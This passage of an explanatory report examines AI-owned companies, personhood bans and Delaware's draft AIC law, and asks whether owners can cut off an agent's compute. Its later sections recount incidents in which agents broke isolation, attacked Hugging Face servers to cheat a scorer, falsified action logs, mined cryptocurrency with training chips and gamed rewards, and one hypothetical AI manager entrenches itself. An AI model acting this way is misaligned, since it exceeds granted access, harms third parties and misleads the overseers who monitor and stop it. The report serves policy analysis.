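A court can dissolve one AI-owned company, as Milei points out, but a legislature would find it much harder to abolish all of them once they were common. If they held 5% of a country's assets, for example, their employees, the banks that lent to them and the businesses they supplied would all have reason to oppose abolition. The companies themselves could pay for a campaign against it. The US Constitution also requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, whether the owner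 is a person or a company.

Bans on AI ownership are easier to reverse than laws that allow it, because repealing a ban would not take property from anyone. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) argues that American states are closing the question permanently, because none of their laws expires or requires a scientific review. This is an exaggeration, since a later legislature can repeal an ordinary law.

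The article argues more convincingly that laws can discourage research without forbidding it. In 1996, Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its funding to promote gun control. Research on gun violence remained legal, but funding for it fell by 96% and took 24 years to recover. The article therefore suggests that bans on AI personhood should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them.

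If legislators allowed AI ownership for ten years, AI-owned companies would by then have money to spend on getting the law renewed. No such companies would exist to lobby legislators at the end of a ten-year ban.

This is a strong argument for waiting, but it does not justify a permanent ban. AI systems might eventually have experiences and interests that matter in themselves. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance of this within a decade was 25–30%, but adds that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, which argues against AI personhood, the legal scholar Lawrence Solum felt that rejecting personhood for AI resembled the reasoning of American slave owners, though he eventually rejected the comparison.

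Even a conscious AI system might not need property. Laws against cruelty protect animals, which own nothing. Opponents of AI ownership could accept similar protections for AI systems and still hold that only humans should own property.

### People behind an ownerless company

People could also use AI-owned companies to avoid responsibility for their own decisions. Brakel compares this to setting up a foreign subsidiary. A firm could let an AI entity take risks that the firm would not take itself, then let the entity fail if something went wrong.

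Suppose a chemical company could earn $2 million a year from a process that has a 5% chance each year of causing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year, so a company that had to pay for it would not use the process. If an AI-owned company with $1 million of assets ran the process instead, it could lose at most $1 million, so its expected loss would be only $50,000 a year. The chemical company could still collect most of the $2 million by charging the AI-owned company for equipment and licences.

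Ordinary subsidiaries with limited liability allow much the same thing. But a subsidiary has a parent that owns its shares, and courts sometimes make the parent pay if it has abused the arrangement. An AI-owned company might have only suppliers and customers, so a court would have to find that one of them was really in control before making it pay.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the main scholarly version of this argument in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They concluded that legal personality for AI systems was morally unnecessary and would cause legal trouble. People could use such systems as liability shields, and people harmed by an AI system could have no effective way to obtain compensation.

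Something similar has happened without AI. The International Tin Council, which governments set up to stabilise the price of tin, collapsed in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 Britain's highest court refused to make the member governments pay the council's creditors, because the council was a legal person in its own right.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant wrote while the European Union was considering a new legal status for robots. In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study several ways to compensate people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The Parliament also suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused.

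More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personality in 2018, and the European Commission never proposed such a status. In 2020 the European Parliament itself took the position that AI systems neither have nor need legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the companies and people that supply or use AI systems.

Insurance would answer part of the objection. If an AI-owned company had to insure itself for $100 million before running the chemical process, the premium would probably exceed the $2 million the process earned. But the law could require the same insurance from a human-owned company, so this is not a reason to prefer AI ownership.

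### American laws against AI personhood

Since 2022, legislators in twelve US states have introduced bills that deny AI systems legal personhood, declare them non-conscious or take related steps, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Four of these bills have become law, according to both that article and AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*.

| State | What the measure does | Status |
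|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals, objects and parts of the environment | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies AI legal personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood | Law since 2024; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person" | Passed in April 2026 and since counted as law |
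| Oklahoma | Denies AI personhood | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026; a committee recommended it in April |
| Ohio | Denies AI personhood, property and company office | Pending in June 2026 |

Several sponsors mainly wanted to keep companies responsible for their products. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and worried that the maker of a self-driving car might blame the software for a crash (Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026)).

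California has addressed that worry without mentioning personhood. Since January 2026, defendants there who developed, modified or used an AI system have been unable to escape liability by claiming that it caused the harm autonomously, as National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) explains.

The bans affect legal title much more than control. AI systems already could not own property, so the four laws mainly prevent courts and officials from changing that. They do not stop an AI agent from managing a company's data centre, or from controlling one without holding legal title to it.

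Laws that deny legal personhood to AI systems may not stop AI-run companies from owning property, because the legal person is the company, not the AI system that makes its decisions. Tennessee, for example, has excluded AI from its definition of a natural person but recognises companies that make decisions through software.

Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further and would bar AI systems from serving as a director, officer, manager or "similar role" in any company. It would also make them legally incapable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property. Yet the next clause assigns to the person responsible for an AI system any assets that the system manages, so AI systems would evidently go on managing assets under the bill.

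A company could probably comply by appointing a human manager who accepted whatever an AI agent recommended. The part of the bill most likely to affect such a company is owners' separate duty to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over AI systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety. A court would have to decide whether a manager who approved hundreds of decisions a day without understanding them would satisfy that duty.

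## Who has the last word in a company run by AI

An Ohio bill would forbid AI systems from managing companies, while a draft law in Delaware would create a type of company that must have an AI manager. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), 68% of the Fortune 500 were incorporated in Delaware in 2022, so other states pay attention to its company law.

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a draft dated 2 June that does not yet name a sponsor. It would create a new form of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AIC would be a legal person with one owner, called the member. An AI agent would manage it, as in an A-corp, but a state committee would decide who could form one. AICs could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials can exempt participants from particular rules.

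### What the owner could still decide

The draft divides decisions between the AI manager, the member and the state:

| Decision | Who could make it | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Running the business from day to day | AI manager | 81-301 |
| Paying out profits | AI manager or member | 81-406 |
| Changing the agent's structure, abilities or training | Member | 81-205 |
| Changing the company's stated purpose | Member | 81-202 |
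| Suing in the company's name | Member | 81-702 |
| Selling the company | Member, but only as a whole | 81-502 |
| Closing the company | Member, a court or the trial's administrator | 81-601, 8009 |

The AI manager could not own the company, because a member has to be a living human or one of four kinds of Delaware business entity, and the member holds the whole residual claim. Under the draft, the AIC would own the assets and only the member could start a lawsuit in the AIC's name, although WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* describes the agent as able to own assets and file lawsuits.

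The member would have more power over profits than the shareholders of an ordinary Delaware corporation, where the board decides on dividends. An AI manager that preferred to reinvest all the profits could not legally refuse the member a payout, as long as the company kept enough capital.

The member would find it harder to change ordinary business decisions. Suppose an AIC owned the data centre of 10,000 chips, and the member wanted to drop a profitable customer but the AI manager disagreed. The member could not cancel the contract itself, because membership alone would give it no authority to act for the company. It could write the instruction into the operating agreement, the company's internal rules, which the manager must follow. But the agreement cannot change the rule that the manager runs the business, so a court might refuse to enforce a clause that gave the member control of everyday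 decisions.

The member has more certain but blunter powers to narrow the company's purpose, alter the agent or close the company. Altering the agent might be difficult if it ran on a model rented from an AI developer, since the developer would control most of the model's training.

The draft has no clause on dismissing the AI manager, although the member's power to choose the manager probably implies a power to replace it. If the AIC had no manager, the member would run the business but would have to appoint another AI agent within 30 days, or a court could dissolve the company. The member could therefore replace one AI manager with another, but would have to move the business into a different kind of company to return to human management permanently.

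Under section 81-405, the member also owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. In most companies, whoever manages the business owes these duties, but the draft does not expressly impose them on the AI manager. A member might breach them by altering the agent to favour the member's other businesses. Only the member can sue in the AIC's name, so the member would have to sue itself to enforce them. The duties would probably matter mainly if the AIC failed and a receiver tried to recover money for its creditors.

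### When the owner would have to pay

The member would have limited liability, but Section 81-303 allows claims against the member in these cases:

- The AIC lacked adequate capital at the time of the harm, and a court finds that it was merely the member's instrument or acted as its agent.
- The member used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law.
- The member caused or allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.

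The draft defines "wilful" broadly enough to cover someone who did not know that the law prohibited such conduct but should have. The member would also remain liable under other laws for its own wrongdoing.

Courts sometimes make owners pay an ordinary company's debts when the company is merely their instrument. An AIC's member would be safe from that argument if the AIC had adequate capital. In return, the AIC would have to meet a capital requirement that most companies do not face. It would need to be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its kind of business. Its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it would need at least that amount in cash. Delaware's secretary of state would set the minimum, but the draft gives no figure.

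The requirement that an AIC have enough capital for its business could discourage owners from using AICs to avoid paying for accidents. If an AIC with $1 million ran the chemical process from the earlier example, a court might find that the AIC had never had enough capital for such a dangerous business. But the court would probably decide this only after the accident, and the draft does not require insurance.

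Another clause could make the member's liability much larger. The member must make further contributions whenever the AIC needs them to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose the minimum is $500,000 and an AIC has $2 million in assets and $1 million in debts. Its agent then causes $6 million of damage:

claims against the company = $1 million + $6 million = $7 million

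assets needed = $7 million + $0.5 million = $7.5 million

further contribution = $7.5 million − $2 million = $5.5 million

Under ordinary limited liability, the member would lose its stake in the company, and creditors and victims would be left $5 million short. Read literally, the contribution clause would make the member cover that shortfall and restore the minimum capital. But Section 81-303 protects the member from the AIC's debts, including liability "by way of contribution". A court would have to decide which clause prevailed, unless legislators resolved the conflict first.

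Many laws also depend on what somebody knew or intended, which is hard to establish when no human made the decision. The draft presumes that an AI agent and its AIC know anything the agent can derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. An agent trained on a large part of the internet could therefore be presumed to know an enormous range of facts. These presumptions would help victims sue the company, but they would not show what the member knew. Fasken is unsure how they would work in practice.

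### Who could stop a trial

The member could end a trial at any time. The secretary of state, who would administer the sandbox or appoint someone to do so, could also suspend a trial immediately and order the AIC's dissolution. To do so, the secretary would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the participating company was about to break the law, depart from the AIC's approved purpose or act against Delaware's interests.

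The participant could appeal to the Sandbox Committee, but the secretary of state chairs that committee, and nobody could appeal its decision to a court. Creditors, the secretary of state and the attorney general could separately ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC. Even a successful sandbox trial would have to finish within 24 months, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

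These powers would give humans the last word in law, but an order would work only if somebody could stop the agent. Each applicant would have to swear that it had the technical ability to do so and describe its emergency measures. The committee would judge whether the plan was sufficient, but the draft does not require the applicant to demonstrate that it works.

### A human at the end of the ownership chain

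Every AIC in the trial would start out as the property of another company or organisation. An applicant must be an entity organised under Delaware law, the definition of an entity excludes individuals, and the successful applicant becomes the AIC's sole member. In most descriptions of the plan, the member could be a person or an entity.

People would normally own that company, but the draft does not guarantee it. Suppose a woman owns a Delaware company that forms an AIC. After the committee approves the trial, she sells her company to the AIC. The AIC now owns the company that owns it, and no human owns either. Section 81-201 stops an AIC from being the member of an AIC, but the member here is an ordinary company. The draft also regulates the sale of an AIC, but she sold the company that owned it.

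The secretary of state could still intervene by treating the purchase as outside the AIC's purpose or contrary to public policy, if someone noticed it. The committee could also adopt a rule requiring human owners. Both safeguards depend on officials' discretion, because no clause requires the applicant to name the people who ultimately own it.

The draft requires the member to name a human representative, whose contact details go to the AIC's registered agent, the firm that receives its legal documents. That firm must have a person at its office during normal business hours. A court could therefore deliver a summons to a person, but neither the representative nor the person at the office would have to own any part of the AIC or be liable for its debts.

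### The critics and the sponsors' replies

The plan's main promoters are John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), they argue that AI agents will do business whether or not legislators approve. They expect that if agents have no legal form in the United States, this business will move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.

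The law professor David Hoffman called the idea "a solution in search of a problem". An ordinary company can already let an AI agent make its decisions, with humans formally in charge. Andrew Baker, another law professor, accepted that the draft might give businesses some legal certainty, but thought the most likely result was "an overly generous liability shield" (Financial Times, quoted in TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*). Patibanda-Sanchez denies trying to shield anyone and says the aim is to define exactly where liability falls.

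The draft partly supports both sides. As Baker's criticism suggests, it would protect an adequately capitalised member from arguments that can succeed against ordinary owners. But if courts enforced the duty to contribute more capital, a member could pay far more than the owner of an ordinary company. The draft does not make clear which result would follow, so it does not yet provide the certainty its sponsors want.

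The law professor Christopher Bruner complains more broadly that Delaware has no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies might cause. He hopes officials will keep dangerous businesses out of the trial, but the draft excludes only banking by name. AI agents have also escaped from technical sandboxes, the sealed computing environments where developers test them, which has added to these concerns. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state's AI sandbox subcommittee, told WHYY in response that Delaware's sandbox is a legal framework. He compared a technical sandbox to a firewall and Delaware's to a fire code, which nobody scraps when a fire gets through a wall.

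Callahan is right that these are different, but Delaware's legal sandbox would still depend on technical controls. An agent that escaped its owner's computers might keep running after officials had dissolved its company. Fasken warns that an agent able to alter its own activity log could influence the evidence inspectors use to assess it. The firm also describes limits coded into the agent and automatic checks before each action, but the June draft includes neither.

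In autumn 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about the plan. Comer feared that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Meyer had earlier defended the trial as a way to regulate the technology in a confined space and keep "some human control".

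Transparency is a weak point. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise to test AI-run business "in daylight", and an AIC would have to tell its trading partners that it was part of a temporary trial. But the documents that participants gave the state would not be public records. The committee would have to publish a final report, but interim reports would be optional. Delaware's Department of State also declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership behind the plan.

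Delaware has a financial interest too. Company fees and taxes bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Texas and Nevada are competing for Delaware's companies. Fasken reports that Patibanda-Sanchez has cited revenue from AICs as part of the reason for the plan. The draft sets an annual tax of $1,000 per AIC, so AICs would have to become very common to matter to the budget.

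As of 30 November 2026, the proposal was pending, and the legislature was due to return in January 2027. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the elected members of each chamber because it imposes a tax and fees.

### Argentina's bill and its optional shareholders

The bill that Milei and Sturzenegger sent to Argentina's Congress on 29 May 2026 contains two different forms of company, and neither would let an AI system own itself. Their later newspaper article, which provoked Harari, made the plan look more radical by describing companies in which human shareholders were optional.

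Under Article 14 of the bill, an automated company would do business through algorithms or AI agents without needing employees. It would have to include the word "Automated" in its name, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The company, not the AI agent, would be the legal person. The bill would also allow any type of company to have a single owner, and let one such company own shares in another. An automated company might therefore have no direct human shareholders, as is also true of an ordinary subsidiary.

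Articles 258 to 265 cover decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which run partly on rules programmed into a blockchain. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes a DAO as a company that could have no shareholders. It would still need a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature. A human promoter would also have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. This would help a supplier owed money for setting up the DAO, but perhaps not someone its software defrauded five years later.

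Reports conflict on who could administer an automated company. CNA reported that the bill required a human administrator. But iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires read the original text as allowing AI agents to fill the whole board. The two readings may be compatible if a human legally represents the company to outsiders while AI agents make its decisions and so control it in practice.

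More than 30 civil society organisations criticised this gap in the bill, objecting that a company could have a legal representative in name only and no documented human supervision. They asked the Senate to delete both new company forms and to rewrite Article 102 so that a human would have to authorise every significant act a company took through AI. Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026) reports that Sturzenegger himself had called the plan an "experiment". The main industrial employers' association, the Unión Industrial Argentina, also wanted both forms removed because it feared legal uncertainty, according to Minutouno's *No hay imputación sin personas*.

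In August, after the objections of the previous weeks, the government decided to change the provisions on automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, promised to require responsible humans. But the new wording had not appeared by the time the organisations wrote to her in September, according to C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas*. Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026), a report on the Senate's votes in late November, does not list the companies bill, and the bill does not appear to have become law.

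A rival bill in Argentina's lower house would set a stricter requirement for human involvement. Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* would also permit automated companies with limited liability, but each would need a person living in Argentina who was responsible for its compliance with the law. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, limited liability would lapse for obligations that arose during the vacancy, and administrators and owners who had tolerated the vacancy would have to pay those debts themselves.

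The rival bill would also require companies to identify the human who ultimately controls or benefits from them, however many other companies stand in between. A circle of companies like the one in the Delaware example could not comply by naming another company, but it might still name a human paid to take the blame, as nominee directors sometimes are today.

### Companies with no members

Creating a company without an owner may not require a new law. In 2014, the American law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a method using the limited liability company, or LLC, an ordinary form in every US state. A person forms an LLC, becomes its only member, and adopts an operating agreement requiring the company to do whatever a piece of software decides. She then transfers the software and some money to the company, and resigns.

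A company left with no members would still be a legal person, with property and instructions to obey the software. The software would control everything the company owned, though it would own nothing in law. Nobody would hold the residual claim, so profits would build up inside the company. Nobody would have an owner's right to change or replace the software, although a court might still dissolve the company.

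State laws often dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain time, such as 90 days. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement can override this rule. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez recount a similar argument from Nay's 2023 essay in *Science*, that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge.

Delaware's draft would prevent this for AICs, because an AIC would dissolve when it had no member and its operating agreement could not change that. But the draft would not affect LLCs under existing law, so someone who wanted an ownerless company would have no reason to choose an AIC.

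Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, warned in "Algorithmic Entities" (2018) that companies without human controllers would probably succeed first in crime. The threat of prison does not deter software, as Harari later argued too, and a company would give it a legal identity to operate behind. LoPucki also doubted that any one government could stop this, because companies can move to another jurisdiction and governments compete to attract them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also expect AI-run business to move to wherever the law allows it, but they conclude that Delaware should allow it under supervision.

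The main legal objection to Bayern's method is that it may not work. The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued that courts would be unlikely to read the statutes as permitting companies with no members, since legislators had not intended to allow them. A judge could also treat the founder as still in control if she kept the passwords or received the money.

Practical obstacles come earlier. When a company opens an account, US banks generally have to identify a human being with significant responsibility for it. The founder could give her own name and resign later, but she would then risk investigation if the company committed fraud. A company that held only cryptocurrency might avoid banks, but it would struggle to lease a data centre without anyone asking who was behind it.

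According to an unconfirmed claim, an AI agent formed a company called Aineko LLC in Ohio in May 2026. The identity of its legal member is also unconfirmed. An agent may well be able to complete the forms, but that would not make it an owner, just as filing them for a client does not make a paralegal one. Any valid member would have to be a human or an entity the law recognises. If the company had no member, it would face the same doubts as Bayern's.

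## Whether owners can take compute back

An owner's legal right to dissolve an AI-run company does little unless somebody can also cut off the AI's compute. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both cut off compute to their own models, but only partly and temporarily.

### Six points of control

Suppose an AI agent manages the example data centre of 10,000 chips. People could stop it at any of six points:

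| Point of control | Who holds it today | What would weaken human control |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The site's operator and its electricity supplier | Software runs the power supply, with no manual override |
| Building | The owner or landlord, whose staff guard the site and replace broken parts | Robots that obey the agent do the guarding and repairs |
| Chips | The company with legal title, or its lender after a default | The agent also runs on chips that belong to someone else |
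| Cloud account | The cloud provider and the customer that opened the account | Providers accept accounts with no person or company behind them |
| Access keys | The company's administrators | The agent holds the only administrator key |
| Payment | The bank and the account holder | The agent earns cryptocurrency and its suppliers accept it |

The electricity supply, the building and the chips are the hardest parts of a data center for an AI system to take over, because they are physical. A technician can cut the electricity at a circuit breaker whatever the software is doing, provided the breaker has a manual switch and the technician can reach it. But this also stops every customer's work at the site, and it doesn't stop copies of the AI system running elsewhere.

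A company that rents chips may be better placed to stop an agent than the company that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Either can end a job running on its own models with a command, but the cloud company that owns the hardware might have to break a contract to do the same.

An AI system could take over accounts, keys and payments more easily, because doing so requires only software and a supplier willing to deal with the system. According to *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026), everything an agent does at present ultimately depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys.

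Xu proposes to remove this dependence. Chip owners would list their hardware and prices on a blockchain, and agents would bid from their own wallets. Software would release payments automatically, and agents would buy electricity in a similar way. No bank or cloud provider would have to approve an agent as a customer. Each chip owner could still unplug its own machines, but an agent with money could move to another supplier, so no single owner could stop it. For now, an agent that needs a large amount of compute has few suppliers to choose from, since five companies own most of the world's supply.

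An agent that works through somebody else's account can lose access if the user withdraws permission or the platform refuses to deal with automated users. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask whether the user or the platform should hold the residual control right. Suppose a company would have to spend $2 million adapting an agent to one platform and expects $3 million in benefits. Once the company has spent the money, the platform can demand half the benefits and threaten to block the agent if the company refuses. A company that foresees this won't invest, because it would get back only $1.5 million.

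Giving users an unconditional right to delegate would remove this hold-up problem, but it would leave agent providers with too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and other people. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certification. A platform would have to admit agents that met standards for security, auditing and user authorisation, but could refuse the rest. The platform would have less power to cut off an agent, but the agent would not gain control over its own access, because the user could always withdraw permission.

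### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI used computers without authorization, including servers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. It intended each agent to work in isolation.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

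The agents were trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents already had the answer but expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not make that check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

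The message board let the agents combine the computing power of separate test runs. The agents also ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which it does not name.

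Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some early warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May, during training, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Their staff rebuilt the internal service the agents had been using, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board and internet access again.

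Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. An OpenAI security alert drew attention to the agents on 19 July, eight days after they had first run code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI then began stopping the test runs, and the next day it connected them to the attack. It also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible (the file of numbers that makes up the model). When OpenAI asked for the stolen credentials to be revoked, it learned that they already had been (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

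By then the attack on Hugging Face had largely faded because many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The remaining agents had also found little that helped them cheat. An agent whose run is over has no compute, however many passwords it has collected. But some agents set up automatic programs to send information to the board after their runs had finished, and other agents could build on it.

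In OpenAI's account, nothing the agents did prevented staff from stopping them on 19 July. But for more than a week, nobody at the company knew about the attack. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it had not applied such monitoring to these tests. It made this calculation after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

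There is little outside evidence about how the incident ended. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied mainly 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the later break-in at OpenAI's own cluster. They found falsified records of an agent's actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All the falsifications they saw were small, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. But the same methods could mislead staff who rely on transcripts to decide when to stop an agent.

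### Diverted chips at Alibaba

In an earlier case, an AI agent called ROME used some of a company's own chips to mine cryptocurrency during training, although nobody had instructed it to. Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, described the incident in their technical report on training the agent. The mining took compute away from the training and made the training more expensive.

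A firewall at Alibaba's cloud service flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, then traced the traffic to the agent by comparing the times of the alerts with the training records. The account comes from the team that trained the agent, and it shows that the agent diverted compute, not that the team lost control of that compute. The mining took place within training runs that the team had started and could presumably end.

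The ROME case resembles an employee using office computers for a private business. The compute's owner can still stop it, but has to find out first, and people investigating odd network traffic do not usually suspect the software being trained.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both OpenAI and Anthropic withheld compute from their models in 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August but continued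 to hold back some smaller experiments, according to its *Path to Astra*.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found.

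Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still off, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February the company had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

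These pauses are good evidence that AI developers can still take compute away from their most capable models. In their accounts, neither company mentions a model interfering with a pause. But the companies were acting as users of compute and did not need to own the chips to stop a training run. Stopping a training run is also easier than stopping an agent that runs a business, because no customers, suppliers or employees depend on a training run daily.

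The evidence on whether owners are willing to take compute back is more mixed. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams temporarily stopped developing most new features. But both companies limited what they stopped. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed on 19 August that neither was stopping altogether. Anthropic said then that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, but twelve days later it disclosed its own partial pause.

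The shortness of a pause does not prove that commercial pressure ended it. Both companies say they resumed after improving their safeguards, but outsiders have been able to check only part of this claim. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

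People also make smaller, less noticed decisions about whether to stop something. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms and left the environments in use. OpenAI paused one internal model and later restored limited access under new controls. It has since adjusted those controls to reduce unnecessary interruptions, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Such adjustments are sensible if the alarms are false, but each one makes it a little less likely that somebody will stop an agent that has done something wrong.

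### Agents that pay for their own hosting

An owner can usually stop an agent by ceasing to pay for its compute, but not if the agent pays its own bills. The company EigenCloud says it has built such an agent, a cartoonist called Sovra. EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* claims that Sovra keeps its own secrets, increases its own funds and reinvests its revenue without human intervention.

Sovra runs in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents should stay secret even from whoever operates the machine. If the enclave holds the only key to Sovra's wallet, no person can spend the money. The operator could still switch the machine off, which would let the owner take back the compute. But if no backup of the key existed, nobody could then recover the money.

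EigenCloud also describes an agent that runs a newsletter, pays for hosting and buys credits to use an AI model. The hosting company could stop this agent by closing its account, and the model's provider could stop it by refusing its requests. Anyone who can change the agent's code could redirect its spending. EigenCloud does not specify who can change Sovra's code, and it acknowledges that an agent without legal standing remains an extension of the person who deployed it.

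EigenCloud publishes no earnings for Sovra, so its claim that the agent sustains itself is hard to assess, but the price of compute gives some idea of what an agent would need to earn. The example data centre charges $300 million a year for 10,000 chips, or $30,000 per chip. At that price, an agent that needed eight chips around the clock would have to earn $240,000 a year to keep running. The AI-run shop in Anthropic's office had a revenue target of $15,000 a quarter, which would have paid for two chips but no stock.

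Most agents share chips with other users and pay only for what they use, so an agent working as a cartoonist could have very small bills. Agents this cheap may well support themselves before anything resembling a large company does. They would also be easy to overlook, since a hosting company with thousands of paying customers has little reason to check which of them are programs.

### The cost of stopping an agent

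An agent may keep running because nobody is technically able to stop it, or because those who could stop it are unwilling to bear the economic cost. By the companies' own accounts, no agent in the 2026 incidents kept running after its operator tried to stop it, although agents at OpenAI regained internet access that staff had removed. The incidents therefore provide more evidence of late detection and costly pauses than of technical inability.

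At the example data centre, suppose the AI manager uses 5% of the chips for a purpose of its own, which costs the company $15 million a year in lost rent. Replacing the manager would close the site for four weeks:

cost of replacement = $300 million × 28 / 365 ≈ $23 million

The company would take about 18 months to recover that cost, even though a technician could turn off the power in a minute. Shareholders who cared only about this year's profit would leave the manager in place. But if the company kept people trained to run the site and could change over in two days, replacing the manager would cost about $1.6 million, which it would recover within six weeks.

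An agent could become harder to remove without tampering with any shutdown controls if it signed up customers such as hospitals and payment companies. Shutting it down would then harm people who had no part in the dispute between the agent and the owners, and the company might owe them compensation. The owners could not easily tell whether the agent was protecting itself, because an ambitious manager might sign the same contracts for profit. They could limit the problem by arranging backup compute for essential customers in advance.

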